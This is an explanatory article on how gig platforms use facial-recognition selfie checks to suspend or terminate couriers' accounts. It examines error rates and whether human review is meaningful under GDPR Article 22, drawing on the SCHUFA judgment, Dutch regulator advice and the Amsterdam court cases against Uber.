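# Human review of account terminations triggered by facial recognition

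## How a face check leads to a closed account

Many online platforms ask users for a selfie from time to time and use facial-recognition software to compare it with a photo on file. If the software does not match the two photos, the platform may close the account. Platforms usually say that a person reviews the case first. That review is the account holder's main protection against a software error.

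Most of the known cases come from ride-hailing and delivery companies, whose workers lose their income along with the account. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* lists failed selfie checks and expired documents among the most common reasons for losing access. Human review also matters legally because Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with serious effects that a company makes without meaningful human involvement.

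Platforms use "deactivation" for both suspension, a temporary lock on an account, and termination, its permanent closure. The distinction matters because a platform can suspend an account automatically and have a person review the case only before termination.

### From the selfie to the score

Suppose a courier opens her delivery app one evening and a rule in the company's software triggers a request for a selfie. Stuart, a delivery company, asks for a short face video every two weeks and gives the courier 20 minutes to finish once she opens the link, according to its *How Does Face Authentication Verification Work?*. Deliveroo and Just Eat, two food-delivery companies, promised the UK government in 2025 that they would check faces daily, according to Biometric Update's *UK delivery apps increase face verification checks as widespread account sharing alleged*. Just Eat had previously checked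 monthly.

Uber (2017), in an engineering article on its Real-Time ID Check, described how the software checks a photo in three steps. It first looks for a face in the image, and if it finds none, the app asks for another photo. It then extracts features such as eye position and face shape. Finally, it compares those features with those from the account holder's stored photo. This one-to-one comparison is called face verification.

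The comparison produces a similarity score, which the software checks against a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the software reports "different people" and raises a flag. People chose this threshold for all users long before this courier opened her app, but nobody has looked at her selfie yet. She sees only whether she can start work, has to try again, or is locked out.

Reviewers and couriers can both easily misread the score. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns in a set of slides that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match. A score of 0.80 therefore does not mean there is an 80% chance that the two photos show the same person. Each developer also uses its own scale, which may change with the next version of the algorithm, so a reviewer who knows how to interpret 0.80 in one product can't assume it means the same in another.

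Some couriers have been able to have their face checked by a person instead of software, so the checker has no software result to agree with. Uber offered UK couriers a choice between photo-comparison software and a human specialist (*Identity verification*, 2020). Deliveroo gave its Belgian riders a similar option (*Selfie checks to keep your account secure*).

### What the threshold trades

The software can make two kinds of error. A false non-match occurs when it reports that two photos of one person show different people. A false match occurs when it reports that photos of two people show the same person. In face verification, a false non-match harms the rightful account holder because it makes her look as if she has lent or rented out her account. A false match lets an impostor use someone else's account.

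A small invented example shows how reducing one type of error can increase the other. Five selfies by rightful holders score 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.58, the last taken in a dark car park. Five selfies by impostors score 0.77, 0.63, 0.41, 0.25 and 0.12, and the highest-scoring impostor is the account holder's brother.

| Threshold | Rightful holders flagged | Impostors let through |
|---|---|---|
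| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No threshold gets all ten right, because the brother's score is higher than two of the genuine ones. Better photos or a better algorithm could separate the two sets of scores. Without them, raising the threshold lets fewer other people through but wrongly rejects more account holders, and a platform under pressure to stop account sharing has a reason to set it high.

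### When the face points to another account

A courier can also come under suspicion even when her selfie matches her profile photo. Platforms run face searches, which compare one photo with the photos of many people, to find duplicate accounts and people they have already banned. Uber's *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) describes screening new sign-ups for photos connected to a deactivated account.

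The *Known Faces report* from Entrust, a supplier of identity checks, describes how such a search works. The software compares an applicant's latest photo or video with those of earlier applicants in the client's database and returns every match with a score between 0 and 1. Clients can also switch on a name comparison. A matching face under a similar name probably belongs to someone who forgot they had already registered, while a matching face under a different name counts as suspected fraud. Entrust recommends that clients review matches in-house to avoid rejecting genuine users.

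The harmful error in this check is a false match, in which the software mistakes the courier for a stranger whom the platform banned. A high threshold protects her here, though it worked against her in the selfie check. The name comparison does little to protect her, because two strangers whose faces the software confuses will nearly always have different names, and the filter treats that pattern as suspicious.

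The chance of a false match also grows with the size of the database. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, and the platform searches 100,000 photos of banned users. If each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5% for each innocent person searched. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that some search algorithms do not work as a series of one-to-one comparisons, so this arithmetic does not fit all of them. But it shows why an error rate that seems negligible for verification can be serious for search. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers, and banned some of them from its stores, because of false matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

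A search can falsely flag the rightful holder even when the software makes no error. If a client opens a new record each time an applicant retakes a blurred photo, the search will match her with her own earlier record. Entrust therefore advises clients to keep an applicant's retries under one record.

It is hard to tell from Uber's privacy notice for drivers and delivery people (Uber, 2026) whether a European courier's photos go through such a search. The notice uses an asterisk to mark practices that Uber does not carry out in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. The sentence about checking whether a profile photo belongs to any other account has an asterisk, but the entry on cross-comparing profile photos and selfies to detect duplicate accounts does not.

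### How often the software is wrong

NIST runs the main public test of facial recognition algorithms, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an Iris ID algorithm placed 112th of more than 350 on border photographs in a recent edition. At a threshold that lets through one false match in a million, it failed to match 1.08% of pairs of photographs of the same person, or about one pair in 93.

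The 112th place is a more useful guide than the top of the table, since platforms do not necessarily buy the top-ranked algorithm. Deliveroo's *Selfie checks to keep your account secure*, a page for its UK riders, named Onfido, now part of Entrust, as the company's partner. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Onfido's latest algorithm ranked 146th on border photographs in results from January 2026. That suggests a false non-match rate somewhat above 1%, although the two rankings come from different editions and a platform may not use the version or the threshold that NIST tested.

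False matches are more common for some groups of people than for others. In tables last updated in March 2025, NIST breaks down each algorithm's false match rate by sex, five age groups and five regions of birth, and calculates how many times higher the rate is in the group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. It also compares people born in East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with people born in Eastern Europe, women with men, and people over 65 with younger adults. NIST keeps the threshold fixed at an overall rate of 3 false matches in 100,000, but the rate in one group can be much higher than that. These differences appear even with excellent photographs. One cause NIST names is training data with too few faces from the affected group.

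False non-match rates also differ between groups, but NIST attributes much of this difference to photography. Poor lighting under-exposes dark skin, strong light over-exposes fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall and very short people at an angle. NIST's slides include an algorithm that produces more false matches but fewer false non-matches for one group than for another. Members of that group would pass more selfie checks but would also be wrongly matched to other people more often in a face search. A platform that reports a single fairness figure for "face recognition" leaves out one of these effects.

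For its false non-match tables, NIST compares medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits. None of these figures describes selfies that a courier takes at night, perhaps under a street lamp and with a helmet mark on her forehead. Darkness and blur remove detail that the software needs to extract features, which lowers the similarity score for two pictures of the same face. Uber's first selfie screen had a dark background and gave unusable results at night, until engineers made the screen white and raised its brightness to light the driver's face. Uber also found that glasses interfered with matching.

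A poor stored photo can cause a mismatch just as a poor selfie can. Uber wrote in 2017 that unclear profile photos caused most mismatches, and that well over 99% of drivers had passed the check. That percentage counts drivers rather than selfies, so it may leave out failed attempts by drivers who passed on a second try. It also comes from the company that built the system.

Even with a small error rate, frequent checks make it likely that a genuine courier will eventually be flagged by mistake. If 1% of genuine selfies failed, independently of one another, a courier checked monthly would have an 11% chance of at least one false flag in a year. With a check on each of 250 working days, the chance would be 92%. In reality, failures will cluster among certain couriers, such as those with poor profile photos, so a second failure is much weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

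### After the flag

If a courier's selfie falls below the threshold, what happens next depends on the company and the country. When Uber introduced the check for UK drivers, the trade publication TaxiPoint reported that a failed check would lead to immediate suspension while Uber investigated. UK couriers, who may send substitutes, faced a different procedure. Uber told them in 2020 that it would assume they had a new substitute if the face looked wrong and they had not reported a substitute or a change in appearance. It would then ask for the new substitute's details within 24 hours, which a courier who had taken the selfie herself could not provide.

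A Deliveroo courier cannot go online until she passes the identity check. Deliveroo's *How do I complete the identity check?* says she can ask for a manual review, in which "one of our team" looks at the selfie. A person is therefore involved only if she requests it. Stuart promises that an agent will manually review every unsuccessful verification, but it also lists "automatic safeguards" under which a courier who fails twice may be blocked. Stuart says it receives only the verification status from its supplier and stores no video, and it does not explain what the agent looks at.

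Uber has made the most detailed promises about human review, but they vary. In 2021 it claimed "a minimum of two manual human reviews" before any decision to remove a driver, and described a three-person panel for disputed cases, with a second panel if the first could not agree (Biometric Update, *Uber faces more challenges over its face biometric driver ID system*). Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation held by Minnesota's labour department, says humans review the "vast majority" of account access decisions. Uber's *Understanding why drivers lose account access*, written for the UK, promises "meaningful human review at all stages", while its *Understanding why drivers and couriers can lose access to their accounts* offers manual review "where possible". Uber's 2026 privacy notice assigns flagged photos to "specialized customer support agents" without saying how many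 review each case.

Uber's 2025 US post leaves the order of events open to interpretation. Uber writes that agents complete a multi-step review "before any action is taken on the account", but also that a mismatch temporarily blocks the account, which may then be deactivated after a review. Both statements can be true only if the block does not count as an action, even though it stops a courier from working.

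If the reviewer upholds the flag, the platform terminates the account and sends a notice. Just Eat says it emails the courier the reason and the time frame of the behaviour. It does not list the two photos or the score among the email's contents, so the courier may have to contest a comparison she has never seen. She has four weeks to appeal, and Just Eat aims to answer within two. It treats that answer as final and warns that an incomplete form will probably get no response. Uber gives UK drivers four months to request a review. On appeal, a person reviews the case again, but the courier's income has already stopped and she must produce the evidence.

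More reviewers do not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Uber cited its two-review minimum in ITV News' *Uber drivers claim they were fired* (2021) while apologising to a driver, Imran, for a mistake it blamed on "human error". If Uber followed its procedure in his case, at least two reviews failed to prevent the mistake. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that the company also pointed to "robust human review" after settling with Pa Edrissa Manjang, a UK courier who had been locked out after repeated mismatches.

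Almost all of these descriptions could apply to two very different procedures. In one, an agent opens both photos, sees that the selfie is dark and the profile picture is six years old, asks for a better photo and restores the account. This is meaningful review, because the agent has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. In the other, an agent opens a case labelled "face mismatch", clicks to confirm and moves on to the next case. This is nominal review, a formal step with no real influence on the outcome. The company's log may show the same entry for both, so the number of people who looked at a case does not show which took place. The test is whether the outcome would have been different without the reviewer.

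## When Article 22 treats a decision as automated

In the European Union, whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers an account termination depends on whether the human review was meaningful. The article does not apply if a person with real influence over the outcome reviewed the flag before the termination. A termination after only nominal review counts as a solely automated decision, so the platform needs an exception, and it is hard to find one that covers a face check.

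The full text of Article 22 appears in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA. The article has four paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1: a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- Paragraph 2: there are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable protection for her, and decisions to which she has explicitly consented.
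- Paragraph 3: a company that relies on the contract or on consent must give her at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision.
- Paragraph 4: even under an exception, the company may not base the decision on especially sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, unless it meets further conditions.

The courier does not have to invoke this right. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), reads paragraph 1 as a general prohibition on setting up processes that violate it. A platform can therefore break the law by closing an account automatically even if the courier never complains. (The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own Articles 22A to 22D.)

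### Which step is the decision

After checking a user's selfie, a platform's software may report that the faces differ, lock the account and start the termination. Each of these steps can itself be a decision. Fatma Çapkurt, a law lecturer at Leiden University, explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025) that the CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning, which covers acts with economic or social effects and can include a calculated score.

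The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes a similarly broad view, treating any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual as a decision. It argues that a narrower reading would let a computer cause serious consequences without anyone having taken a "decision", leaving the person unprotected. On this reading, an account lock is still a decision even if the platform calls it a security measure or a hold. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, also states that a decision "may include a measure".

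Article 22(1) covers automated processing "including profiling", so a face check can fall under it even if it is not profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as her reliability or behaviour. A platform could reasonably argue that a face check does not do this, because comparing two photos establishes who the courier is and does not predict what she will do. However, a label such as "suspected fraud" comes closer to a judgment about her reliability.

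A suspension and the termination that follows it need to be assessed separately, because Article 22 may apply to one and not the other. When the Dutch authority analysed how software handles tax returns, it treated selecting a return for manual checking and assessing the tax as two decisions, each with its own effects. Similarly, a careful human review before an account is terminated may put the termination outside Article 22 while leaving the earlier automatic lock inside it.

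### When human involvement counts

The usual test for "solely" comes from guidelines by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the group in 2018 and endorsed the guidelines. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the test. Oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

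For a face check, authority means that the agent can clear the flag and restore the account. An agent who can confirm a termination with one click but needs a supervisor's approval to reject it has limited authority. Competence includes being able to interpret a similarity score and recognise a poor photo. The relevant data include both photos at usable quality, the age of the profile picture and the results of earlier checks. The Working Party's wording does not mention time, but an agent with a few seconds per case cannot consider all of this.

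The Working Party also gives the example of software that produces what is in effect a recommendation. If a person reviews it and takes account of other factors before making the final decision, that decision is not solely automated. An agent who sees only the words "face mismatch" has no other factors to consider, so he can do little except trust the software or guess.

A harder case is an agent who opens the two photos that the software compared and concludes for himself that they show different people. He has no new evidence, but he judges the photos himself instead of relying on the score, and he could have reached the opposite conclusion. This should count as human involvement, as long as he actually examined the photos.

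The guidelines are not binding law, but regulators use them. Drawing on them, the AEPD says that a company's data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. A platform would therefore write down, before it closes any accounts, whether agents see a case before the lock, between the lock and the termination, or only on appeal.

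### SCHUFA and the person who follows the score

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people's ability to repay debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. According to the CJEU's judgment, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

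A platform that says its software only raises a flag and a person decides is making much the same defence that the Court rejected for SCHUFA. As Çapkurt sets out, the Court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's calculation of the score met all three. A bank employee received the score and handled the loan application, but this did not change the result because the score largely determined what the bank did. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

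The Court also wanted to close a gap in the applicant's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the applicant could seek an explanation only from the bank, which did not have that information.

It is less clear whether this reasoning applies when the reviewer works for the company that runs the face check. SCHUFA and the bank were separate businesses, but a platform often sets the threshold, receives the flag and employs the agent who confirms it.

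Arguably, it makes no difference whether the score comes from a separate company. Çapkurt concludes that what matters is how the score affects the conduct of the person who receives it. If an outcome is still automated when a bank employee almost always follows a score, it is hard to see why it would not be when a platform's own agent does the same. A rule limited to separate companies would also give businesses a reason to bring their scoring in-house.

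A platform can argue that the Court was worried about a situation with "three stakeholders", in which a person might be unable to enforce their rights against either of two companies. Here, one company controls the whole process and must answer the courier's questions about all of it, so there is less need to treat the flag as the decision rather than as preparation for one. The platform can also argue that agents may usually agree with the software because it is usually right. If nine out of ten flags concern real impostors, a careful agent will uphold nine out of ten. The agent can compare two photos to see whether the software got it right, whereas a credit score predicts something that has not happened yet.

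The reply about agreement rates is right that frequent agreement does not prove a review is nominal, and SCHUFA does not set a percentage above which it becomes so. The reply about company boundaries is weaker. Even if the flag is only preparation, the termination must still pass the Working Party's test, and it fails if an in-house agent confirms flags without examining them. SCHUFA supports this conclusion because the Court looked at what the bank usually did with the score and gave little weight to the bank's formal freedom to decide otherwise.

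Some platforms are also closer to the facts of SCHUFA than the argument implies. Stuart, for example, receives only a verification status from its supplier, so an agent there may know as little about the comparison as the bank did about the credit score. The supplier will often be a processor, a company that handles data on the platform's instructions, in which case the platform remains responsible for the comparison and for explaining it. If the supplier decides for itself how to use the data, for instance by searching a database shared between clients, a courier could argue that the supplier made an automated decision, as SCHUFA did.

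A courier who has just lost her account would still need evidence of how often agents clear a flag, which she does not have. Çapkurt notes that the Court could reach its conclusion because it knew that the bank nearly always refused applicants with insufficient scores. Without such information, Çapkurt writes, the people affected and judges will find it very hard to tell whether a company has broken Article 22.

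### What the reviewer has to know

SCHUFA alarmed the Dutch government, whose tax office uses software to select returns for checking. Çapkurt reports that the government's lawyers, Pels Rijcken, advised in March 2024 that using profiling to select someone for extra checks probably counted as an automated decision in itself. No Dutch sector had legislation allowing this. The state secretary for taxation then asked the data protection authority for its view.

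The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was more permissive. It concluded that public bodies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation on five conditions:

- they have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand;
- they check periodically whether discrimination occurs all the same;
- the selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention;
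- the selection does not automatically have other significant effects;
- the person can find out about the selection.

The advice concerns public bodies, and the authority did not investigate how any of them worked in practice. But the provision it interprets also binds private companies, and the advice's condition for human intervention closely fits the face check. A person must intervene between the computer's choice and its consequences, which requires knowing how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. If the computer alone decides in practice, and the official does not know how the selection rule works, the decision remains fully automated.

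Its tax example sets a minimum for a review. A tax return that an official has checked by hand falls outside Article 22 because the official has at least verified whether the assumption used to select it is true in that case. A face flag is based on the assumption that a low score means a different person. An agent who never compares the faces has not tested that assumption, even if he has filled in every field on the form.

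The condition about other effects matters after a courier has been cleared. Suppose the agent restores her account but the platform keeps the flag on file, and its software uses the flag to require more frequent checks or to lock her out sooner next time. The authority warns that significant effects can easily arise when an organisation automatically stores or shares the result of a selection for other uses. It also readily finds a significant effect when a risk label counts against someone for a long time. Human review of the first flag therefore doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies if the flag later has consequences that nobody reviews.

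In her criticism of the advice, Çapkurt argues that checks for discrimination and openness about the selection are important duties under the GDPR, but do not help to answer whether a decision is solely automated. Her main objection is that Article 22 sets no requirements for how much the official who receives a score must know. In her view, the article aims to prevent decisions that rest on the score alone, so the question should be how far the score determined what the official did.

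Suppose one agent has the knowledge that the Dutch authority asks for, with thorough training on thresholds and image quality, but confirms every flag because his manager counts overrides against him. A second agent has never heard of a threshold, but she always compares the photos side by side and clears the cases where she recognises the courier. On Çapkurt's reading, only the second agent takes the termination outside Article 22, because she influences the outcome. This reading fits SCHUFA better than the Dutch authority's approach does.

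A reviewer's knowledge still matters, though. The Working Party asks for competence, and an agent who believes that a score of 0.40 means a 60% chance of fraud is badly placed to resist the score. Knowledge is best treated as something a reviewer needs to influence the decision, and as evidence of whether she could have influenced it. The authority may have moved in this direction. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, reports that in a draft put out for consultation in March 2025, the authority expected human assessors to have genuine power to overrule an algorithm and to use that power when warranted.

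Çapkurt gives a 2023 pilot in Amsterdam as an example of a review that probably does take a decision outside Article 22. Software scored 1,582 applications for social assistance and marked 408 of them for investigation. Staff then answered a six-question checklist, which included whether the main data behind the score clearly indicated an irregularity and whether the applicant had income or assets. The city introduced the checklist to counter confirmation bias, and staff had discretion over whether to refer a case to a fraud specialist. The city later dropped the software because it could not be certain the software was unbiased, but Çapkurt treats bias as a separate question from whether a decision is solely automated.

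### When the effects are serious enough

This step is usually straightforward for a termination. Ending a courier's contract has a legal effect because it changes her legal position. Even if the platform argues that it only closed her account and left the contract in place, she can no longer earn money through the platform, which is a similarly significant effect. The Dutch authority cites judgments against Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola in which an Amsterdam court took drivers' lost income into account.

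A suspension is more open to argument, because platforms describe it as a temporary precaution. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions about drivers. These included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority found that no person had been involved, and that the decisions affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver cannot make trips or earn. Uber disputes the decision and the size of the fine, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

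The suspensions in that case were based on driving behaviour and customer ratings, not selfies. But a courier who cannot go online loses income whichever software locked her out, so the same reasoning should apply to suspensions triggered by facial recognition. A suspension can fall under Article 22 even if it is described as temporary.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers that having to provide more information is normally not a significant effect, even if it takes some time and effort. A request for a second selfie should therefore not count as significant. An account lock that lasts through a Friday evening's work is harder to dismiss, and one that lasts a week is almost certainly significant. The authority also takes repetition into account, so a minor burden can become significant if the same person has to bear it repeatedly. This matters for a courier whose poor profile photo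 makes the software reject her every few weeks.

Potential effects also count. The authority considers whether a type of decision can significantly affect people, regardless of whether it harmed a particular person. A platform therefore cannot defend an automatic account lock by showing that the courier was off work that day.

### Why the exceptions rarely fit a face check

A solely automated termination with significant effects is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in paragraph 2 applies.

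The contract exception applies only if the automated decision itself is necessary. A platform may argue that it cannot perform its contracts without knowing who is delivering the food, which may justify checking identity. But if trained agents can review flags before the platform closes an account, it is hard to claim that the contract requires software to do so alone. Advertising its human reviewers further weakens a platform's argument that full automation is necessary. Uber and Deliveroo have even let some couriers choose a human check instead of the software.

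The exception for decisions authorised by law requires legislation, so a platform's own fraud policy is not enough. Recital 71 names fraud monitoring and the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which legislation may allow automated decisions. A law that requires identity checks may not be enough either, unless it also authorises an automated decision and protects the person affected. In SCHUFA, the German court that referred the case to the CJEU had serious doubts about a national provision that regulated the use of credit scores but not their creation. The Dutch authority considered a Dutch provision invalid because it left public bodies to devise safeguards that the legislation should have contained.

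Under the GDPR, explicit consent must be freely given, and a courier who must accept automated termination to keep working has little real choice. Consent to a selfie comparison also does not cover losing the account because of the result, so a general "I agree" on the camera screen is not enough.

#### The extra hurdle for biometric data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception applies. An ordinary profile photo falls into this category only when software extracts facial features from it to establish or confirm who someone is. The GDPR's definition of biometric data includes data that confirm a person's identity, so face verification counts as well as face search.

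Under Article 22(4), a company may base an automated decision on biometric data only with the person's explicit consent or where processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest under a proportionate law with specific safeguards. It must also have suitable measures to protect that person. The contract exception alone is therefore never enough for a face check. Even if a platform persuaded a court that automatic termination was necessary for its contract, it would still need the courier's explicit consent to the use of her biometric data, or a law of that kind.

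This leaves one fairly workable way to make an automated termination lawful. The platform first offers the courier a human check that would not lose her any work or pay, and she then explicitly consents to both the biometric comparison and the automated decision. Offering the human check makes her consent more credible, but it also undermines any fallback claim that automation was necessary for the contract.

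If an agent properly examines every flag, the termination may fall outside Article 22, but Article 9 still applies because the software has processed the face of every courier who took a selfie. The platform needs a basis under Article 9 for every comparison, including those that matched.

### Review before the decision and review after it

A termination decision is not solely automated if a person is meaningfully involved before the termination takes effect. Human intervention afterwards, at the courier's request, is one of the safeguards in paragraph 3, and the original decision still counts as automated.

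| Before the termination | After the termination | Position under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful review | Appeal or no appeal | Outside Article 22 |
| No review, or nominal review | Meaningful review on request | Automated; lawful only if an exception and the biometric conditions apply |
| No review, or nominal review | No review, or nominal review | Automated; unlawful if the platform relies on the contract or on consent, because a safeguard is missing |

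A platform may confuse human review after a decision with human involvement in making it. Suppose its software closes a courier's account on Monday, the courier asks for a review on Tuesday, and an agent examines the photos carefully and restores the account on Friday. The software still made Monday's decision without human involvement, and the courier lost four days of income because of it, though the platform may cite the review as proof that people make its decisions. If no exception applied on Monday, the review limits the harm but does not make the closure lawful.

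Suppose a platform has agents confirm every flag before termination and concludes that Article 22 does not apply. It therefore seeks no explicit consent to automated decisions and offers no appeal. If a court later finds that the agents confirmed flags without assessing them, the platform will have no exception to rely on and will lack the required safeguards.

Suspension causes a similar problem when a platform suspends the account first and reviews the case afterwards, as Uber's US post describes. A review at that stage can keep the termination from being an automated decision under Article 22, but not the suspension. The Dutch authority's condition is that the consequences should begin only after meaningful human intervention. A platform that wants to keep immediate suspension needs an exception for it, or has to make it so short that its effects are not significant.

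The review on request must also be substantive. A summary by the law firm Hunton, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, describes a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including any additional information from the person concerned. For a courier, this could be a better selfie, a passport photo or an explanation that she has lost a lot of weight. An agent who looks only at the two photos that produced the flag has not considered her side. Paragraph 3 lists the rights to express her view and to contest the decision separately, so a platform that reopens the case without letting her say anything has given her only one of the three safeguards.

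### The proposed rewording of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. PPC Land reports that the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state explicitly that a company may make a decision solely by automated means even if a human could make it instead.

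The new wording would help platforms most with the contract exception. Today a courier can point to the platform's own human reviewers as evidence that automatic termination is unnecessary. Under the new wording, the availability of human reviewers would no longer rule out full automation. The platform would still have to tie the termination to the needs of the contract, and a nominal review would still not count as meaningful. But some platforms might stop claiming that humans were involved and instead defend the decision as an automated one.

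Changing Article 22 from a right to a list of conditions may matter less in practice, because the CJEU and the Dutch authority already treat the current text as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected does not ask for it.

The rewording was still a proposal in August 2026, when PPC Land described the text of Article 22 as in flux. A separate law, the omnibus on the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). That law postpones duties for high-risk AI systems and does not reword Article 22. Until the EU adopts the GDPR changes, a platform has to judge its terminations by the existing text.

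## How courts and regulators have tested claims of human involvement

Between 2021 and 2026, Dutch judges and the Dutch data protection authority considered several times whether people had really taken part in Uber's decisions to block drivers. They reached different conclusions about similar procedures, largely because they had different evidence. In 2021 a court accepted Uber's description of a team that checked each case. In 2023 a higher court asked what that team had done, and Uber could not show what it had done for three of the four drivers.

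The software in these cases looked for signs of fraud or for low customer ratings and did not compare faces. But a platform that defends a termination after a failed selfie check must also prove that somebody with real influence over the outcome considered the case.

### The two-employee rule

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on a claim by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *March 2021*, a case summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects labour-market information, Uber's Operational Risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa used software to detect possible fraud and closed an account only if two of the team's employees agreed. The court accepted this description and concluded that the decisions were not solely automated.

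The rule is a sensible safeguard in principle because either employee can stop a termination by disagreeing, but how much protection it gives depends on whether the two judge the case independently. Suppose each employee would wrongly confirm 30% of false flags. If they work independently, both will confirm 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second employee sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it nine times out of ten, both will confirm 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, which is only slightly better than the 30% a single reviewer would confirm. Uber could truthfully describe either arrangement as a unanimous decision by two specialists.

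The District Court therefore had a description of who decided and how many had to agree, but this did not establish what either employee had looked at in these four cases. Uber made a very similar claim about its selfie checks in the same year, promising at least two human reviews before removing a driver. A court taking the District Court's approach might well have accepted that claim on the company's word too.

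In a parallel case against Ola, the same court did find one decision fully automated. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings without anyone at the company checking the deductions first, so the court did not have to judge the quality of a review. Under this approach, a company would lose if it had no human step before a decision, and being able to describe one put it in a strong position.

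### An order that Uber did not contest

In a separate case in 2021, the District Court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver, according to *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*, a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The judgment described Uber's decisions as "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", but the order was not a finding that Uber's human reviews were a sham.

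However, this was a default judgment, because Uber did not take part in the case. Under Dutch civil procedure, the court then grants the claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded. Uber said it had learned of the case only a week before it commented, and it called the judgment "automatic and not considered".

The wording of the order also suggests that the court did not investigate how Uber made its decisions. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) quotes the passage that annuls Uber's "automated decisions", which lists the alleged breach of Uber's terms, the alleged fraud, the end of the agreement and the deactivation of the accounts, joined by "and/or". A judge who had heard evidence would more likely say which of these steps the software had carried out than use wording a lawyer might put in a claim to cover every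 possibility.

The order mattered to the six drivers because it gave Uber one week to comply. But it proves very little about Uber's reviews, because nobody presented or tested Uber's account of them. For a courier who wants to show that courts check whether a claim of human review is true, the 2023 appeal is the better case to cite.

### What Uber could not show on appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola. The case about closed accounts involved four drivers. Uber had told each of them that its decision was final and that it would not reactivate the account.

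BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, an analysis by a Serbian law firm, sets out Uber's defence. Uber said that software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for many kinds of fraud, and that two members of the operational risk team then made the final decision. It said internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output, to confirm fraud or rule it out. WageIndicator's *April 2023* places this team in Kraków.

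If the employees had followed those protocols, the decisions would probably have fallen outside Article 22, because the procedure resembles the Working Party's example of a person considering other factors before acting on the software's recommendation. But Uber could not show that the employees had followed the protocols in the cases of drivers 1, 2 and 4.

According to BDK Advokati, Uber did not explain to the court how the employees influenced the decisions. A useful explanation might have included which trips the two employees examined, what they found apart from the ERAF flag, and why they ruled out an innocent reason. Without this, the court knew that employees were supposed to consider other facts but could not tell whether they had.

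Uber also did not establish what qualifications the Kraków employees had, and membership of a "risk team" does not show competence. An employee who understands ERAF's rules can recognise when a pattern that looks like fraud has another cause, but one who knows only that the software flagged a driver has little basis for disagreeing with it. In a dispute over a face check, a platform would also need to say whether its reviewers can compare unfamiliar faces.

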